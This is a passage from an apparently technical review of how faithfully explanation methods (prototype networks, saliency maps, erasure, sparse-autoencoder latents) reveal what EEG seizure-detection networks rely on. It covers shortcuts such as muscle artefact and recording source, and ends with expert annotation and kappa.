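Barnett and colleagues used 50,697 segments from 2,711 intensive-care patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. A total of 124 annotators labelled the middle ten seconds of the segments, and the class with the most votes counted as correct. The table compares ProtoPMed-EEG with SPaRCNet on AUROC and on AUPRC, which averages precision (the share of flagged segments that belong to the class) over all levels of sensitivity. The last column shows how often ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher AUROC when the team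 redrew the test patients at random. Its figures come from the appendix to the preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022).

| Class | AUROC, ProtoPMed-EEG | AUROC, SPaRCNet | AUPRC, ProtoPMed-EEG | AUPRC, SPaRCNet | Redraws with higher AUROC for ProtoPMed-EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 70% |
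| Lateralised periodic discharges | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 96% |
| Generalised periodic discharges | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Lateralised rhythmic delta activity | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 60% |
| Generalised rhythmic delta activity | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 88% |
| Other | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 62% |

Kingery (2024), in *AI Helps Medical Professionals Read Confusing EEGs to Save Lives*, quotes Rudin as saying that the supposed accuracy advantage of black boxes is "just not true" for many important applications. The table supports her claim in this case because the prototypes do not reduce accuracy, though it is much less certain that they improve it.

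The test set contains 35,740 segments from only 761 patients, about 47 each, and segments from the same patient tend to be similar. ProtoPMed-EEG's lead over SPaRCNet was highly significant when the team resampled individual segments, but when they resampled whole patients, the AUROC lead reached the usual 95% threshold for only one class. Barnett and colleagues state that the finding holds either way. The preprint lists the same narrow intervals for SPaRCNet under both methods, so the team may not have resampled the two networks together, in which case the patient-level result could understate the lead. ProtoPMed-EEG also receives 50 seconds of EEG, while SPaRCNet was designed for ten-second samples, and the extra 40 seconds may account for some of the difference.

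Both networks perform worst on seizures. An AUPRC of 0.25 means that, averaged over levels of sensitivity, only about a quarter of the segments flagged as seizures had that label. Performance also fell on 1,500 segments from a second hospital, Brigham and Women's Hospital, where the average AUROC was 0.85, down from 0.91 on the original test set, and the average AUPRC was 0.61, down from 0.74.

### The map of the continuum

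The screen also shows the patient's EEG on a map among thousands of others. Each segment is a point, positioned by PaCMAP, a method for reducing data to two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbouring segments close together. The user can choose a map based on the 1,275 numbers or one based on the six class scores. The second map is shaped like a starfish, with one arm for each class. The segments the network classifies most confidently are at the tips, and thin lines of intermediate segments run between the arms.

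Barnett and colleagues consider this evidence for the ictal-interictal-injury continuum, because separate patterns would form isolated clusters. They picked EEGs along the threads and made videos in which one pattern gradually turns into another. The starfish reappeared when they retrained the network from different random starting values.

The map quickly shows whether the network treats an EEG as typical or borderline. It is weaker evidence about the brain, because the positions come from the network's own class scores. A segment with probabilities of 0.5 each for seizure and lateralised periodic discharges will land between those arms. It may be a real intermediate pattern, or an ordinary seizure with so much artefact that the network cannot classify it.

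The design also encourages the threads, since it includes a dual-class prototype for every pair of classes. But when Barnett and colleagues added a training term that pushes the classes apart, the results got much worse. This result is mild evidence for a continuum, and it doesn't depend on the map.

Flattening adds further distortion. Six classes can all be equally far apart in five dimensions, but on a flat page at most three points can be, so some arms of the starfish must be neighbours and others opposite even if the network places all six classes equally far apart. A clinician therefore can't infer that two patterns are related just because their arms are adjacent.

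The experts' votes are a better check. Barnett and colleagues report that, for segments between classes, the network's probabilities closely match the split in the votes. But one of the four EEGs in the published screenshot received eight votes for seizure and ten for lateralised periodic discharges, and the network gave the latter a probability of 0.97. Measuring the rate of the discharges along a thread would also help, because a steady rise towards the seizure arm would be evidence of a continuum in the EEG itself.

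### Comparing location and shape

Forty-five examples cannot cover every form of abnormal EEG. This is a particular problem for interictal epileptiform discharges, which vary widely in shape and position. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023) applied learned prototypes to these discharges and reported results comparable to those of SpikeNet, a black-box network for the same task. A successor, ProtoEEG-kNN, uses every training sample as an example. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, again including Rudin and Westover, trained it on 12,411 one-second samples with 37 channels each (*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, 2025).

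To take account of location, they altered SpikeNet's layers so that these no longer mix the channels. Software then sets all channels but one to zero and records SpikeNet's score for the one that remains. After scaling, these scores become weights w꜀ that add up to 1, and the similarity between two EEGs is

Σ꜀ w꜀ × s꜀

where s꜀ is their similarity in channel c. The weights resemble a saliency map, except that they are part of the calculation and so cannot misdescribe it. But they may not be good weights, because an EEG with 36 flat channels is unlike any real recording.

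The quantity s꜀ accounts for shape by combining the cosine similarity between the network's vectors for the two channels with comparisons of the raw signals' range, variance and frequency spectrum.

To account for uncertain labels, eight specialists voted on each sample, and its label is the share who saw a discharge. The network's output is the average label of the ten most similar training samples. If six of them are labelled 1 (eight votes out of eight) and the other four are labelled 0.5 (four out of eight), the output is 0.8. Tang and colleagues kept the patients in the training and test sets separate, so the matches for a test sample always come from other patients.

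On 1,937 test samples, ProtoEEG-kNN was right 81.15% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.876. SpikeNet reached 77.12% and 0.844. A version that used learned prototypes instead of neighbours did nearly as well, at 80.24% and 0.866, but it explained only 21% of the variance in the experts' vote shares, compared with 53% for ProtoEEG-kNN. Using all the training samples therefore mainly helped the network reproduce the experts' uncertainty.

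The parts that reflect clinical practice did not improve accuracy. Without the channel weights and the three raw-signal comparisons, the network was right 81.09% of the time and its AUROC rose slightly to 0.885. Tang and colleagues defend these parts by arguing that they produce much closer matches, and give an example. Training a network for accuracy alone evidently does little to produce matches that make sense to a neurologist.

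Periodic patterns need a different change because they repeat. The original prototype network uses the single best match between a prototype and any part of the input, which is reasonable for a visual feature such as a bird's beak. Bingo, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visualization for Critical Care EEG Classification with Prototypical Part Networks*, instead average the top 5% of matches across all times and electrodes, and give each class the score of its best prototype. They tested this on ten-second segments from 329 critically ill patients in Kobe, with five classes including slowing and artefact.

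Accuracy rose from 47.6% with the original scoring to 55.6% with the new version, while a conventional network reached 52.0%. The new version recognised 61.1% of the segments with rhythmic delta activity, the best result of any model, but only 35.5% of those with seizures, below the conventional network's 37.8%. This is probably because each prototype is a waveform from one electrode, too short to show how a seizure evolves. No segment contained a part whose similarity to a prototype of its correct class exceeded 0.6, the threshold that Bingo and colleagues had set for an input to count as well represented, so even the correct classifications were based on poor matches.

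### Matches for hidden reasons

The main objection to all these networks is that two EEGs may be close in the network's representation for reasons that a reader cannot see. A small example shows how. Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for rhythmic activity and one for muscle artefact, and that a seizure prototype from a convulsing patient is (3, 4). A patient who is merely chewing has (0, 5), and one in a non-convulsive seizure has (5, 0). The cosines with the prototype are

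(3 × 0 + 4 × 5) / (5 × 5) = 0.8 for chewing

(3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6 for the non-convulsive seizure

The chewing patient's EEG is the better match, but the screen would show a real seizure with a correct similarity score of 0.8. A hurried reader might notice sharp, fast activity in both traces and accept the alarm.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated the problem with bird photographs. They compressed the images of half the species and trained prototype networks on the mixture. When they tested uncompressed versions of the same photographs, which look almost identical, the similarity to the prototypes fell sharply. The networks had learned to rely on traces of compression, but the displayed matches did not reveal this. An EEG detector could similarly learn to rely on the filter settings of one ward. Hoffmann and colleagues add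 that such flaws are easy to spot in bird photographs but much harder in medical images.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked the projection step by replacing a network's bird prototypes with the closest-matching parts of car photographs. The network still identified bird species with 85% accuracy, so good accuracy is not evidence that the examples mean anything to a person.

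Nobody manipulated the EEG networks in this way, but the ProtoEEG-kNN results also show that an accurate detector can give poor matches as explanations. When five EEG specialists ranked possible matches by similarity, they put the learned-prototype version's choice first only 5% of the time, against 10% for a random EEG with the same label. That version still had an AUROC of 0.866. Its matches may have been poor because it had few prototypes to choose from.

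Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the final steps of their network, ProtoPMed-EEG, are interpretable, and that a clinician has to infer how much weight it gives to amplitude or the interval between discharges. They therefore measured whether similar EEGs end up close together. For each test segment, they found the ten nearest others and counted how many had the same majority label. The average was 71% for ProtoPMed-EEG and 65% for SPaRCNet, but for seizures it was 31% and 23%, so most of a typical seizure's nearest neighbours had a different label. They also compared how the experts' votes were spread. The average cross-entropy, where lower is better, was 1.53 for ProtoPMed-EEG and 1.55 for SPaRCNet.

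These measures do not answer the objection, because they test whether neighbours share a label, not why they are neighbours. A network that grouped convulsive seizures by their muscle artefact would score well. So would one that recognised individual patients, since the neighbours came from the same test set and Barnett and colleagues do not mention excluding segments from the same person. The black box, which is not considered interpretable, scores nearly as high.

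The team also provides more relevant evidence by showing the nearest test segments for eight prototypes. These segments resemble the prototype in amplitude and in the interval between peaks, as well as in class. This makes a crude mismatch less likely for those prototypes, but it doesn't rule out that the network relied on something else the segments share.

A matched EEG can be useful even if the reason for the match is unknown. A neurologist can use a similar trace labelled by 20 experts as she would a page in an atlas. If the matched EEG looks nothing like her patient's, she has grounds to doubt the output. One participant in the reader study of ProtoPMed-EEG said that finding comparable EEGs was what the AI "seemed to struggle the most with".

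Two methods can also help narrow down the reason for a match. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several training images for each prototype, so that a viewer can look for what they have in common. This fails if the examples have two things in common, as convulsive seizures do. *Prototype-based sleep micro-structure learning for explainable and robust multimodal recognition* describes a 2026 network for sleep recordings that adds a written rule to each prototype. The rule lists the frequency features most relevant to the match and whether each is above or below its usual level.

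The most direct test comes from Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. They alter one visible property of an image at a time, such as its colour or texture, and measure how far its similarity to the prototype falls. In the example above, a second convulsive seizure at (3, 4) has a cosine of 1 with the prototype. Removing its rhythm leaves (0, 4) and lowers the cosine to 0.8, while removing its muscle artefact leaves (3, 0) and lowers it to 0.6. The muscle artefact therefore matters more to the match than the rhythm. With real EEG the test would be less precise, because muscle artefact overlaps in frequency with beta activity and a filter would remove some of both.

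## Do the explanations show what the network relies on?

A convulsive seizure produces a rhythmic discharge and jaw-muscle artefact in the same EEG channels at the same time. Two detectors could both raise an alarm, one because of the discharge and the other because of the artefact. A hospital would want only the detector that responds to the discharge. A faithful explanation should distinguish the two detectors, and an example with four samples shows which kinds of explanation can.

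### Two detectors with the same map

Take four consecutive samples from one temporal electrode. The discharge contributes a slow wave, r = (1, 1, −1, −1), and the jaw muscle a faster one, m = (1, −1, 1, −1). The electrode records their sum:

x = r + m = (2, 0, 0, −2)

Detector A multiplies each sample by the matching entry of r and adds up the results. Detector B does the same with m. Both arrive at

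2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4

and both raise an alarm. Gradient times input gives the map (2, 0, 0, 2) for detector A and (2, 0, 0, 2) for detector B. Since both detectors are linear, integrated gradients, relevance propagation and SHAP also give this map if they take a flat EEG as the reference. The map is correct in both cases, because the first and last samples do account for the whole score. It just doesn't show which of the two signals in those samples mattered.

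Now suppose each detector has an internal layer with two numbers, the amount of discharge p and the amount of muscle artefact q, both equal to 4 in this example. Detector A outputs p and detector B outputs q. A probe would find both features in both detectors, so probing alone can't distinguish them either. Erasing q by setting it to its average, say zero, does distinguish them, because detector A still outputs 4 while detector B's output drops to 0.

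Defenders of saliency maps can fairly reply that the scores can be converted into frequencies. In this example, the converted map for detector A scores the slow wave 4 and the fast wave 0, and the map for detector B does the reverse. Conversion would also distinguish the detectors on a real recording with a 5 Hz discharge and muscle artefact mostly above 20 Hz, but not if the seizure began with fast activity in the beta band, where muscle artefact also lies. In that case, erasure might still distinguish them if experts had labelled enough examples of each signal.

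Neither method works if the two signals share a frequency band and always occur together in the available recordings. If p equals q in every window, both features vary with the internal layer along the same direction, (1, 1), so erasing either feature removes both, and both detectors' outputs fall to zero. The only remedy is to collect recordings in which one signal occurs without the other, such as those of people chewing without a seizure and of patients in non-convulsive seizures. A hospital that has those recordings can simply run both detectors on them and see which one raises an alarm over chewing.

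Erasure can also mislead when a network has more than one way to reach the same output. If p and q are both 4, a detector that outputs the larger of the two would still output 4 after either one was erased, so a researcher who erased one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that it used neither. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that later components in trained networks partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head. It also gives an example from neuroscience of the opposite error, in which an intervention overstates a region's importance. Permanent damage to one brain region in a zebra finch causes only a temporary deficit in its song, but suddenly silencing the same region disrupts the song at once because it also upsets the circuits downstream. The identical drops that six different erasures caused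 in LaBraM on TUSL may have had a similar cause.

### Random weights and deleted samples

Some saliency maps hardly depend on the network at all. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for this in 2018. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels. The map should change substantially in both cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of saliency methods, treats these checks as necessary but not sufficient.

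In the four-sample example, if detector A's weights become (0.5, −0.2, 0.9, 0.3), its map changes from (2, 0, 0, 2) to (1, 0, 0, −0.6). The method therefore passes, but it still can't distinguish detector A from detector B. The two middle samples score zero whatever the weights are, because the signal there is zero, so that part of the map reflects only the EEG.

Some methods fail the randomisation check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that the explanations from one variant of relevance propagation barely changed. The paper attributes this to values that grow so large on the way back through the network that the last layers hardly matter. It also notes that the check has known shortcomings when randomisation starts from the output end, as it did here.

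An untrained network is also a useful control for scores that rate explanations. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) evaluates networks that remove artefacts from EEG, using recordings for which the clean signal and the true artefact are known. On recordings with motion artefact, the trained network scored 0.375 for preserving the clean EEG and the untrained one 0.009. But the untrained network scored 0.639 for its explanations, slightly above the trained network's 0.618. *Beyond Reconstruction* therefore considers the explanation score only after there is evidence that a network does something worth explaining.

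Probes also need an untrained control. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) trained a linear classifier on the output of REVE to detect seizures in CHB-MIT, a public collection of children's recordings. The AUROC was 0.793 with pretrained weights and averaged 0.691 with random weights, so the random weights achieved about two-thirds of the pretrained network's lead over chance. On a Korean dataset for diagnosing dementia, random weights scored higher than pretrained weights (0.667 against 0.570). A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that a network learned the feature in pretraining.

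Another common test deletes parts of the window, starting with those the map scores highest, and plots the network's output along the way. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. The reverse test starts from an empty window and inserts the highest-scoring parts first. *Cortical-SSM* (2025), which introduces a network for decoding imagined movements from EEG, reports that its maps beat random orders in both tests. The maps of detectors A and B would also pass the deletion test, since deleting the first and last samples takes both scores to zero, so passing it confirms which samples hold the evidence but doesn't show what the network detects in them.

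The most relevant deletion results for seizures come from *EEG-Xplain* (2026), which compares six saliency methods on EEG foundation models. One of its tests uses generalised periodic discharges from a Temple University collection. It divides each window into stretches of time and correlates each stretch's saliency rank with how much confidence the network loses when that stretch is removed. For CBraMod, one of the models, the correlation was 0.8 for integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs). However, there were only five stretches, and a random ranking of five would reach at least 0.8 about 7% of the time (8 of 120 possible orders). BIOT, with nine stretches, had positive correlations for all six methods, two of them significant. LaBraM's correlations were low for all six, so a saliency map of LaBraM may highlight the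 wrong second of a periodic pattern for a neurologist.

*EEG-Xplain* calls agreement between methods a common rule of thumb for reliability. The rule has a limit, because in the four-sample example all four methods agree perfectly on a map that fits both detectors.

The result of a deletion test can also depend on what replaces the deleted channels. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) randomly disabled about half the channels in several foundation models. BrainOmni lost 12.8 points of balanced accuracy on average when the team replaced the missing channels with zeros, but only 2.4 points when they left those channels out entirely. Most of the 12.8-point loss came from the model's reaction to flat channels. A deletion test that fills in zeros could therefore make a map appear to show the evidence the network uses when it mainly highlights channels that confuse the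 network when flat.

### Known answers, from simulation to heartbeats

One way around these problems is to use EEG for which the right explanation is known beforehand. Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal did this in 2023 with simulated recordings. According to Širca and colleagues, relevance propagation and gradient times input both passed the standard checks in that study. The study covered convolutional and simpler networks but not transformers, which EEG-PRISM's simulation added three years later.

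*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, May 2026) applied a version of relevance propagation designed for transformers to LaBraM. As a check on real EEG with a known answer, the researchers trained LaBraM to detect heartbeats from the EEG alone. The heart's electrical field spreads to the scalp and is strongest at the electrodes nearest the heart. LaBraM reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, and in all five training runs the relevance was concentrated at Iz, the closest of the 64 electrodes to the heart. This is reassuring, but it is an easy case because the signal has one source and one obvious place to find it.

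They then trained LaBraM to tell which fist people were closing or imagining closing. Only two of the five fine-tuned runs exceeded 70% balanced accuracy on new people. The other three did little better than chance, as did the runs with a frozen or untrained starting network. In the unsuccessful runs, the maps highlighted electrodes around the eyes. A target had appeared on the left or right of the screen to tell participants which fist to use, so the networks had probably learned to use eye movements.

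Širca and colleagues found independent support for this in the same public recordings. Most of their models lost more accuracy without the electrodes that should not matter for movement than without those over the motor cortex. But the explanation is incomplete, because people in the test group presumably looked at the target too, and it is not clear why a network that had learned eye movements would fail on them.

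In the successful runs, the relevance lay over the sides of the head, towards the front. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues noticed that these electrodes are closer to brain areas linked with eye movements than to those that control the hand. To test this, they trained 20 new runs in each of three conditions. Mean balanced accuracy was 66.4% with all electrodes, 63.5% with only the ten suspect electrodes and 58.4% without those ten. This is good evidence that the electrodes highlighted by the map matter, although also removing ten other electrodes for comparison would have made it stronger. It does not show whether the useful signal came from the brain, the eyes or the muscles near the temples.

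The same uncertainty appeared when they trained LaBraM to predict whether people in virtual reality felt positive or negative. Relevance was consistently high over the left temporal region, where face and neck muscles might cause artefacts. The team could not tell whether the relevance reflected muscle or brain activity, which is the problem of detectors A and B in a real recording.

They also checked the maps by deletion, on the best of their fist-closing runs. For each window they removed the ten most relevant channels one by one, replacing each with the average signal, and computed

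drop = sign(G(x)) × 1/(L + 1) × Σₛ [G(x) − G(x after s removals)]

where G(x) is the network's output, L is the number of removals and the sum runs from s = 1 to L. The sign is needed because a negative output means "left" and a positive one "right". The average drop was 0.80 for relevance propagation, 0.34 for gradient times input and 0.05 for a random order. When they used one order for all windows, taken from the averaged map, the drop for relevance propagation was 0.39. An averaged map, which is the kind a hospital would use to vet a detector, was therefore only about half as effective as a separate map for each window.

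Maps from different training runs often had nearly the same pattern but with every sign reversed, so electrodes that counted for an answer in one run counted against it in another. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore interpret only the size of the scores. Averaging may cause some of the reversals. Relevance adds up roughly to the network's output, so a map averaged over both classes adds up roughly to the average output, and a slight tilt towards one class could decide its sign. If so, maps of single alarms would reverse less often, but nobody has checked this. Until somebody does, clinicians should hesitate to read red as "evidence for a seizure" and blue as "evidence against".

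None of these experiments involved seizures, but Širca and colleagues produced maps for seizure detectors trained on the Siena recordings. CBraMod's relevance was concentrated over the temporal electrodes, while the other models' maps were diffuse. The team considers a plausible map necessary for trust but not sufficient, because in one movement task several models showed the expected central peak alongside frontal relevance that probably came from the eyes. They did not examine incorrect outputs, so their maps don't explain any false alarms.

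### When a bigger edit looks like a concept

Internal methods need controls just as much. To name a latent in a sparse autoencoder, researchers often remove a feature from the input and see which latents react. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues tested this approach with the alpha rhythm. They used two EEG foundation models, CBraMod and REVE, and DINOv3, an image-pretrained network that received each EEG as a picture. They tested each network on three datasets and at three depths, for a total of 27 configurations.

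In each one they filtered out either the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) or an equally wide control band (30 to 34 Hz). If f is the share of tokens on which a latent is active, the response ratio is

R = mean of |f without alpha − f unaltered| / mean of |f without control band − f unaltered|

where both means run over all latents in the dictionary. R averaged 7.33 and was above one in all 27 configurations. Taken alone, this suggests that the dictionaries are full of alpha latents, even in a network pretrained on pictures.

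But EEG has much more power at 10 Hz than at 32 Hz, so removing alpha also changed the signal 3.4 to 8.3 times as much, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues therefore matched the two edits. They measured the size of an edit as

D = ‖x − x′‖² / ‖x‖²

where x′ is the filtered EEG, and mixed the more heavily altered version with the original until both had the same D. The filtered version gets a weight of

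λ = √(D of the smaller edit / D of the larger edit)

For instance, if D is 0.36 when alpha is removed and 0.01 when the control band is removed, then λ = 1/6, and the matched edit weakens alpha by a sixth instead of removing it.

After matching, the mean ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42, the median was 1.24, and 19 of the 27 configurations stayed above one.

| Network | Mean ratio after matching | Configurations above one |
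|---|---|---|
| REVE | 1.81 | 9 of 9 |
| CBraMod | 1.41 | 7 of 9 |
| DINOv3 | 1.02 | 3 of 9 |

The preference for alpha nearly disappeared in the image network but remained in the EEG networks. This fits the idea that the preference reflects something learned from EEG, but Cao and colleagues are more cautious because the networks also differ in other ways, including the size of some dictionaries.

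The remaining effect depends on how the size of an edit is measured. Dividing the original responses by the spectral energy removed instead gave a mean ratio of 0.28, with no configuration above one. The matched edits were also mild, with a typical λ of 0.12 in the dataset with the strongest imbalance, so the experiment shows how latents react to a slightly weaker alpha rhythm. The test recordings came from only 2, 4 and 15 people in the three datasets.

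Cao and colleagues use these results to separate three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

- *Sensitivity*: the latents change when one edits the input.
- *Specificity*: they change more for this edit than for a range of other edits of the same size.
- *Meaning*: a latent represents the feature, and so deserves its name.

The full-strength experiment supports only sensitivity. The matched experiment goes further, but it has only one control band and so does not establish specificity. To examine what the latents mean, the team used unaltered EEG to check whether those that reacted most selectively to alpha removal also tracked the amount of alpha from trial to trial. The average correlation was −0.07, so they are not simple alpha detectors. In absolute value, the correlation was still somewhat stronger than for comparable latents, at 0.14 against 0.10. The experiment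 did not test whether the latents affect the network's output.

This work did not use seizure recordings either, but the three claims transfer easily to seizure detectors. Suppose a developer says that one latent represents chewing. To show sensitivity, the developer would filter out muscle artefact and check that the latent responds. Specificity would require the latent to respond less to equally large reductions in delta, alpha and eye-movement signals. To support the stated meaning, the latent should also be active when people chew and quiet when they don't. To claim that the latent causes false alarms, the developer would have to change it and see the alarms stop.

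The same criticism applies to the deletion tests for saliency. Most saliency methods multiply by the signal, so the parts they mark tend to have high voltage. Deleting those parts removes more of the EEG than deleting random ones, and the output may fall further for that reason alone. *Cortical-SSM* and Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues both compared their maps with random deletions, not with deletions that removed as much of the EEG, so amplitude may partly explain the advantage of 0.80 over 0.05.

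### Names that don't survive retraining

A latent's name is also of limited use if the latent disappears when somebody retrains the autoencoder. Hu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that individual latents can be unstable across separately trained autoencoders, while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible, so the autoencoders cover the same patterns but divide them up differently.

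For example, one dictionary might have the directions (1, 0) for rhythmic discharge and (0, 1) for muscle artefact, while another might have (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both pairs can reconstruct any activation in the same plane, but each latent in the second dictionary mixes the two signals. A technician who had learned from the first dictionary to trust "latent 1" as a sign of a real discharge would, with the second, be relying on a latent that contains more muscle artefact than discharge. Erasing the whole plane would have the same effect with either dictionary.

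There is little direct evidence on this for EEG. Cao and colleagues trained most of their autoencoders only once, and the few they repeated were not part of the matched comparison. A sensible precaution would be to train several autoencoders on the same detector and name only the latents that recur. This would take little effort compared with having a neurologist label thousands of latents.

The reversed signs in the relevance maps are a different kind of instability. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues retrained the network being explained, so the runs could have learned different things. With autoencoders, only the description of the detector changes.

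### Recognising the hospital

A network can also learn to recognise where a recording came from. Suppose 80% of the seizure windows in a training set come from one hospital and 80% of the seizure-free windows from another. A detector that recognised only the hospital could classify 80% of those windows correctly without using any seizure activity in the EEG.

Zare tested whether five foundation models (LaBraM, CBraMod, REVE, EEGMamba and BIOT) encode which collection a recording came from. She gave them recordings from two dementia research collections, one Western and one from Seoul, and used a linear classifier on their representations to identify the collection. The AUROC was 1.000 for all five models. It stayed at 1.000 when she reduced the representations to 50 numbers and when she used 88 recordings from each collection. It fell to about 0.5 with shuffled labels, so the classifier was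 not simply memorising.

The perfect score is less surprising because the two collections had been processed differently. One had a 50 Hz filter and standardised amplitudes, while the other had a 60 Hz filter and its original amplitudes. For REVE, Zare removed these differences by limiting both collections to 0.5–40 Hz and standardising every window, and the AUROC was still 0.999. REVE also separated two Western collections perfectly. The amplifier, electrodes, patients and diagnoses all differ between collections, and Zare does not attribute the result to any one of them.

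The experiment shows that a network encodes the source of a recording, but it does not show that a seizure detector uses this information. On CHB-MIT, the information could hardly help a detector, because all the recordings come from one hospital and Zare took the seizure-free windows from the same recordings as the seizures. The risk that a detector relies on the source is greatest when a developer combines collections with different proportions of seizures, a natural choice when seizures are scarce.

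A saliency map would be a poor way to find such a shortcut. Suppose the hospital and a burst of spikes each add 1 to the seizure score. If the network infers the hospital from the entire window, the map spreads that contribution over all 3,800 samples of a window in DeepSOZ's format, or about 0.0003 per sample. If the burst lasts 40 samples, each gets 0.025 and looks 95 times as bright. A reader would see only the burst, even though the hospital contributes just as much to the score.

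Erasure can find properties that are spread out in this way. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) shows this for a person's identity. In LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, the share of variation due to identity was 13 to 89 times what random data would give, and fine-tuning increased it. After the team erased identity with LEACE, a linear probe could no longer recognise people, and accuracy at the actual task rose by 6 to 12 points in the main datasets where each person contributed recordings to both classes.

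These were resting recordings for tasks such as detecting sleep loss, not seizures. But the method would be worth trying on seizure detection, which has the same structure because a patient's EEG contains both seizure and seizure-free windows. Part of the identity signal in LaBraM and CBraMod was the general slope of the frequency spectrum, which differs from person to person. The slope spans every band, so even a frequency map would probably not have highlighted it.

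### Which faults each method finds

Internal methods are better than saliency maps at finding when a detector relies on cues spread thinly across the whole recording, such as those that identify the hospital, the patient or the amplifier. They can also separate signals that occur in the same channels at the same time, as with detectors A and B, if someone has labelled both signals and has recordings in which each occurs without the other.

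Saliency maps are better at finding local faults that nobody suspected. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues discovered that their networks were using signals from the eyes without first listing possible shortcuts. A probe for eye movements would have found this only if someone had thought to build one. Maps can also reveal a fault in a single alarm, such as a loose electrode that produced all the evidence. Internal analyses that combine the channels, such as those of SleepFM and the 63-feature audit in *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, would probably miss that electrode.

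For example, nobody knows whether CBraMod is responding to seizures in the temporal lobe or to muscle artefact from chewing on the Siena recordings. The map from Širca and colleagues highlights the temporal electrodes, where many seizures begin and where chewing produces the most artefact. The method used in the 63-feature audit could distinguish between the two, but the audit's list doesn't include muscle artefact.

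## What an explanation can be checked against in the clinic

Suppose a detector raises an alarm with the explanation "periodic discharges at 2 Hz over the left temporal lobe". Erasure and deletion can test whether the network responded to that pattern, but not whether the pattern is in the EEG or whether it came from the brain. To check that, a neurologist needs a record of what the EEG contains that was made independently of the detector. Most such records are the opinions of other neurologists who looked at the same trace.

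### What could serve as the truth

The most common reference is the start and end time of each seizure. These times can test whether an explanation takes a clinician to the right part of a long recording, but they can't test a saliency map of a two-second window in the middle of a seizure, because every sample there has the same label. The result also depends on how much overlap counts as a match. In *Detecting seizure onset and offset times using human intelligence*, Flynn, McCafferty and colleagues (2026) compared an algorithm's seizure times with one expert's in recordings from rats. More of the algorithm's intervals counted as correct when any overlap was enough than when one interval had to contain the other.

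Expert annotations of individual channels also record where a seizure appears. If an expert marks a seizure at T7 and F7, a map that highlights T8 is suspect. But the annotations can't be used to tell whether a highlighted area over T7 reflects a discharge or jaw muscle activity.

Explanations that use names, including probes, labelled latents and prototypes, can be checked against named EEG patterns, such as "lateralised periodic discharges" in the standard critical-care terminology. A name usually applies to a whole segment, so it gives little information about which samples or channels mattered.

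Of the references an explanation can be checked against, the seizure onset zone, the region where a patient's seizures begin, depends least on anyone's reading of the scalp EEG, provided it is identified through surgery or electrodes inside the skull. EEG-PRISM's onset test used clinical notes, which are a weaker reference. If the seizures stop after a surgeon removes a region, that region very probably included the onset zone, though it may also have included much other tissue. If they continue, the surgeon may have removed the wrong region or too little of the right one. Intracranial electrodes record only where surgeons place them, so they can miss the onset zone. A faithful map can also miss it, because a detector may respond to a seizure only after the seizure has spread.

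Simulated EEG, as used in EEG-PRISM's first test, provides an exact answer to check an explanation against, but a network may process a simulated source differently from a real seizure.

The public collections mostly have the simpler labels. *Evaluation of the Relation between Ictal EEG Features and XAI Explanations* (Sánchez-Hernández, Torres-Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes three of the collections below, and *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) used the Helsinki annotations.

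| Collection | Patients | Seizure labels |
|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | 23, mostly children | Start and end times |
| Siena | 14 adults | Start and end times, seizure type, side and lobe of onset |
| Temple University seizure corpus (TUSZ) | 315 adults and children | Start and end times by channel, seizure type |
| Helsinki | 79 newborns | Separate markings by three experts |

Two other Temple University collections have labels for periodic discharges, spike-and-wave and artefacts such as chewing. None of the four collections in the table includes intracranial recordings or surgical outcomes, although the CHB-MIT patients were in hospital to be evaluated for possible epilepsy surgery.

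### How far experts agree

Raw agreement is a poor measure when seizures are rare. Two readers who each call 2% of EEGs a seizure at random will agree on 96% of them, nearly always because both answered no. So although technologists and neurophysiologists agreed on seizures and status epilepticus in 97% of 1,528 recordings, as Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*, report, the percentage alone does not show that they recognised the same seizures. Researchers therefore use kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

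κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

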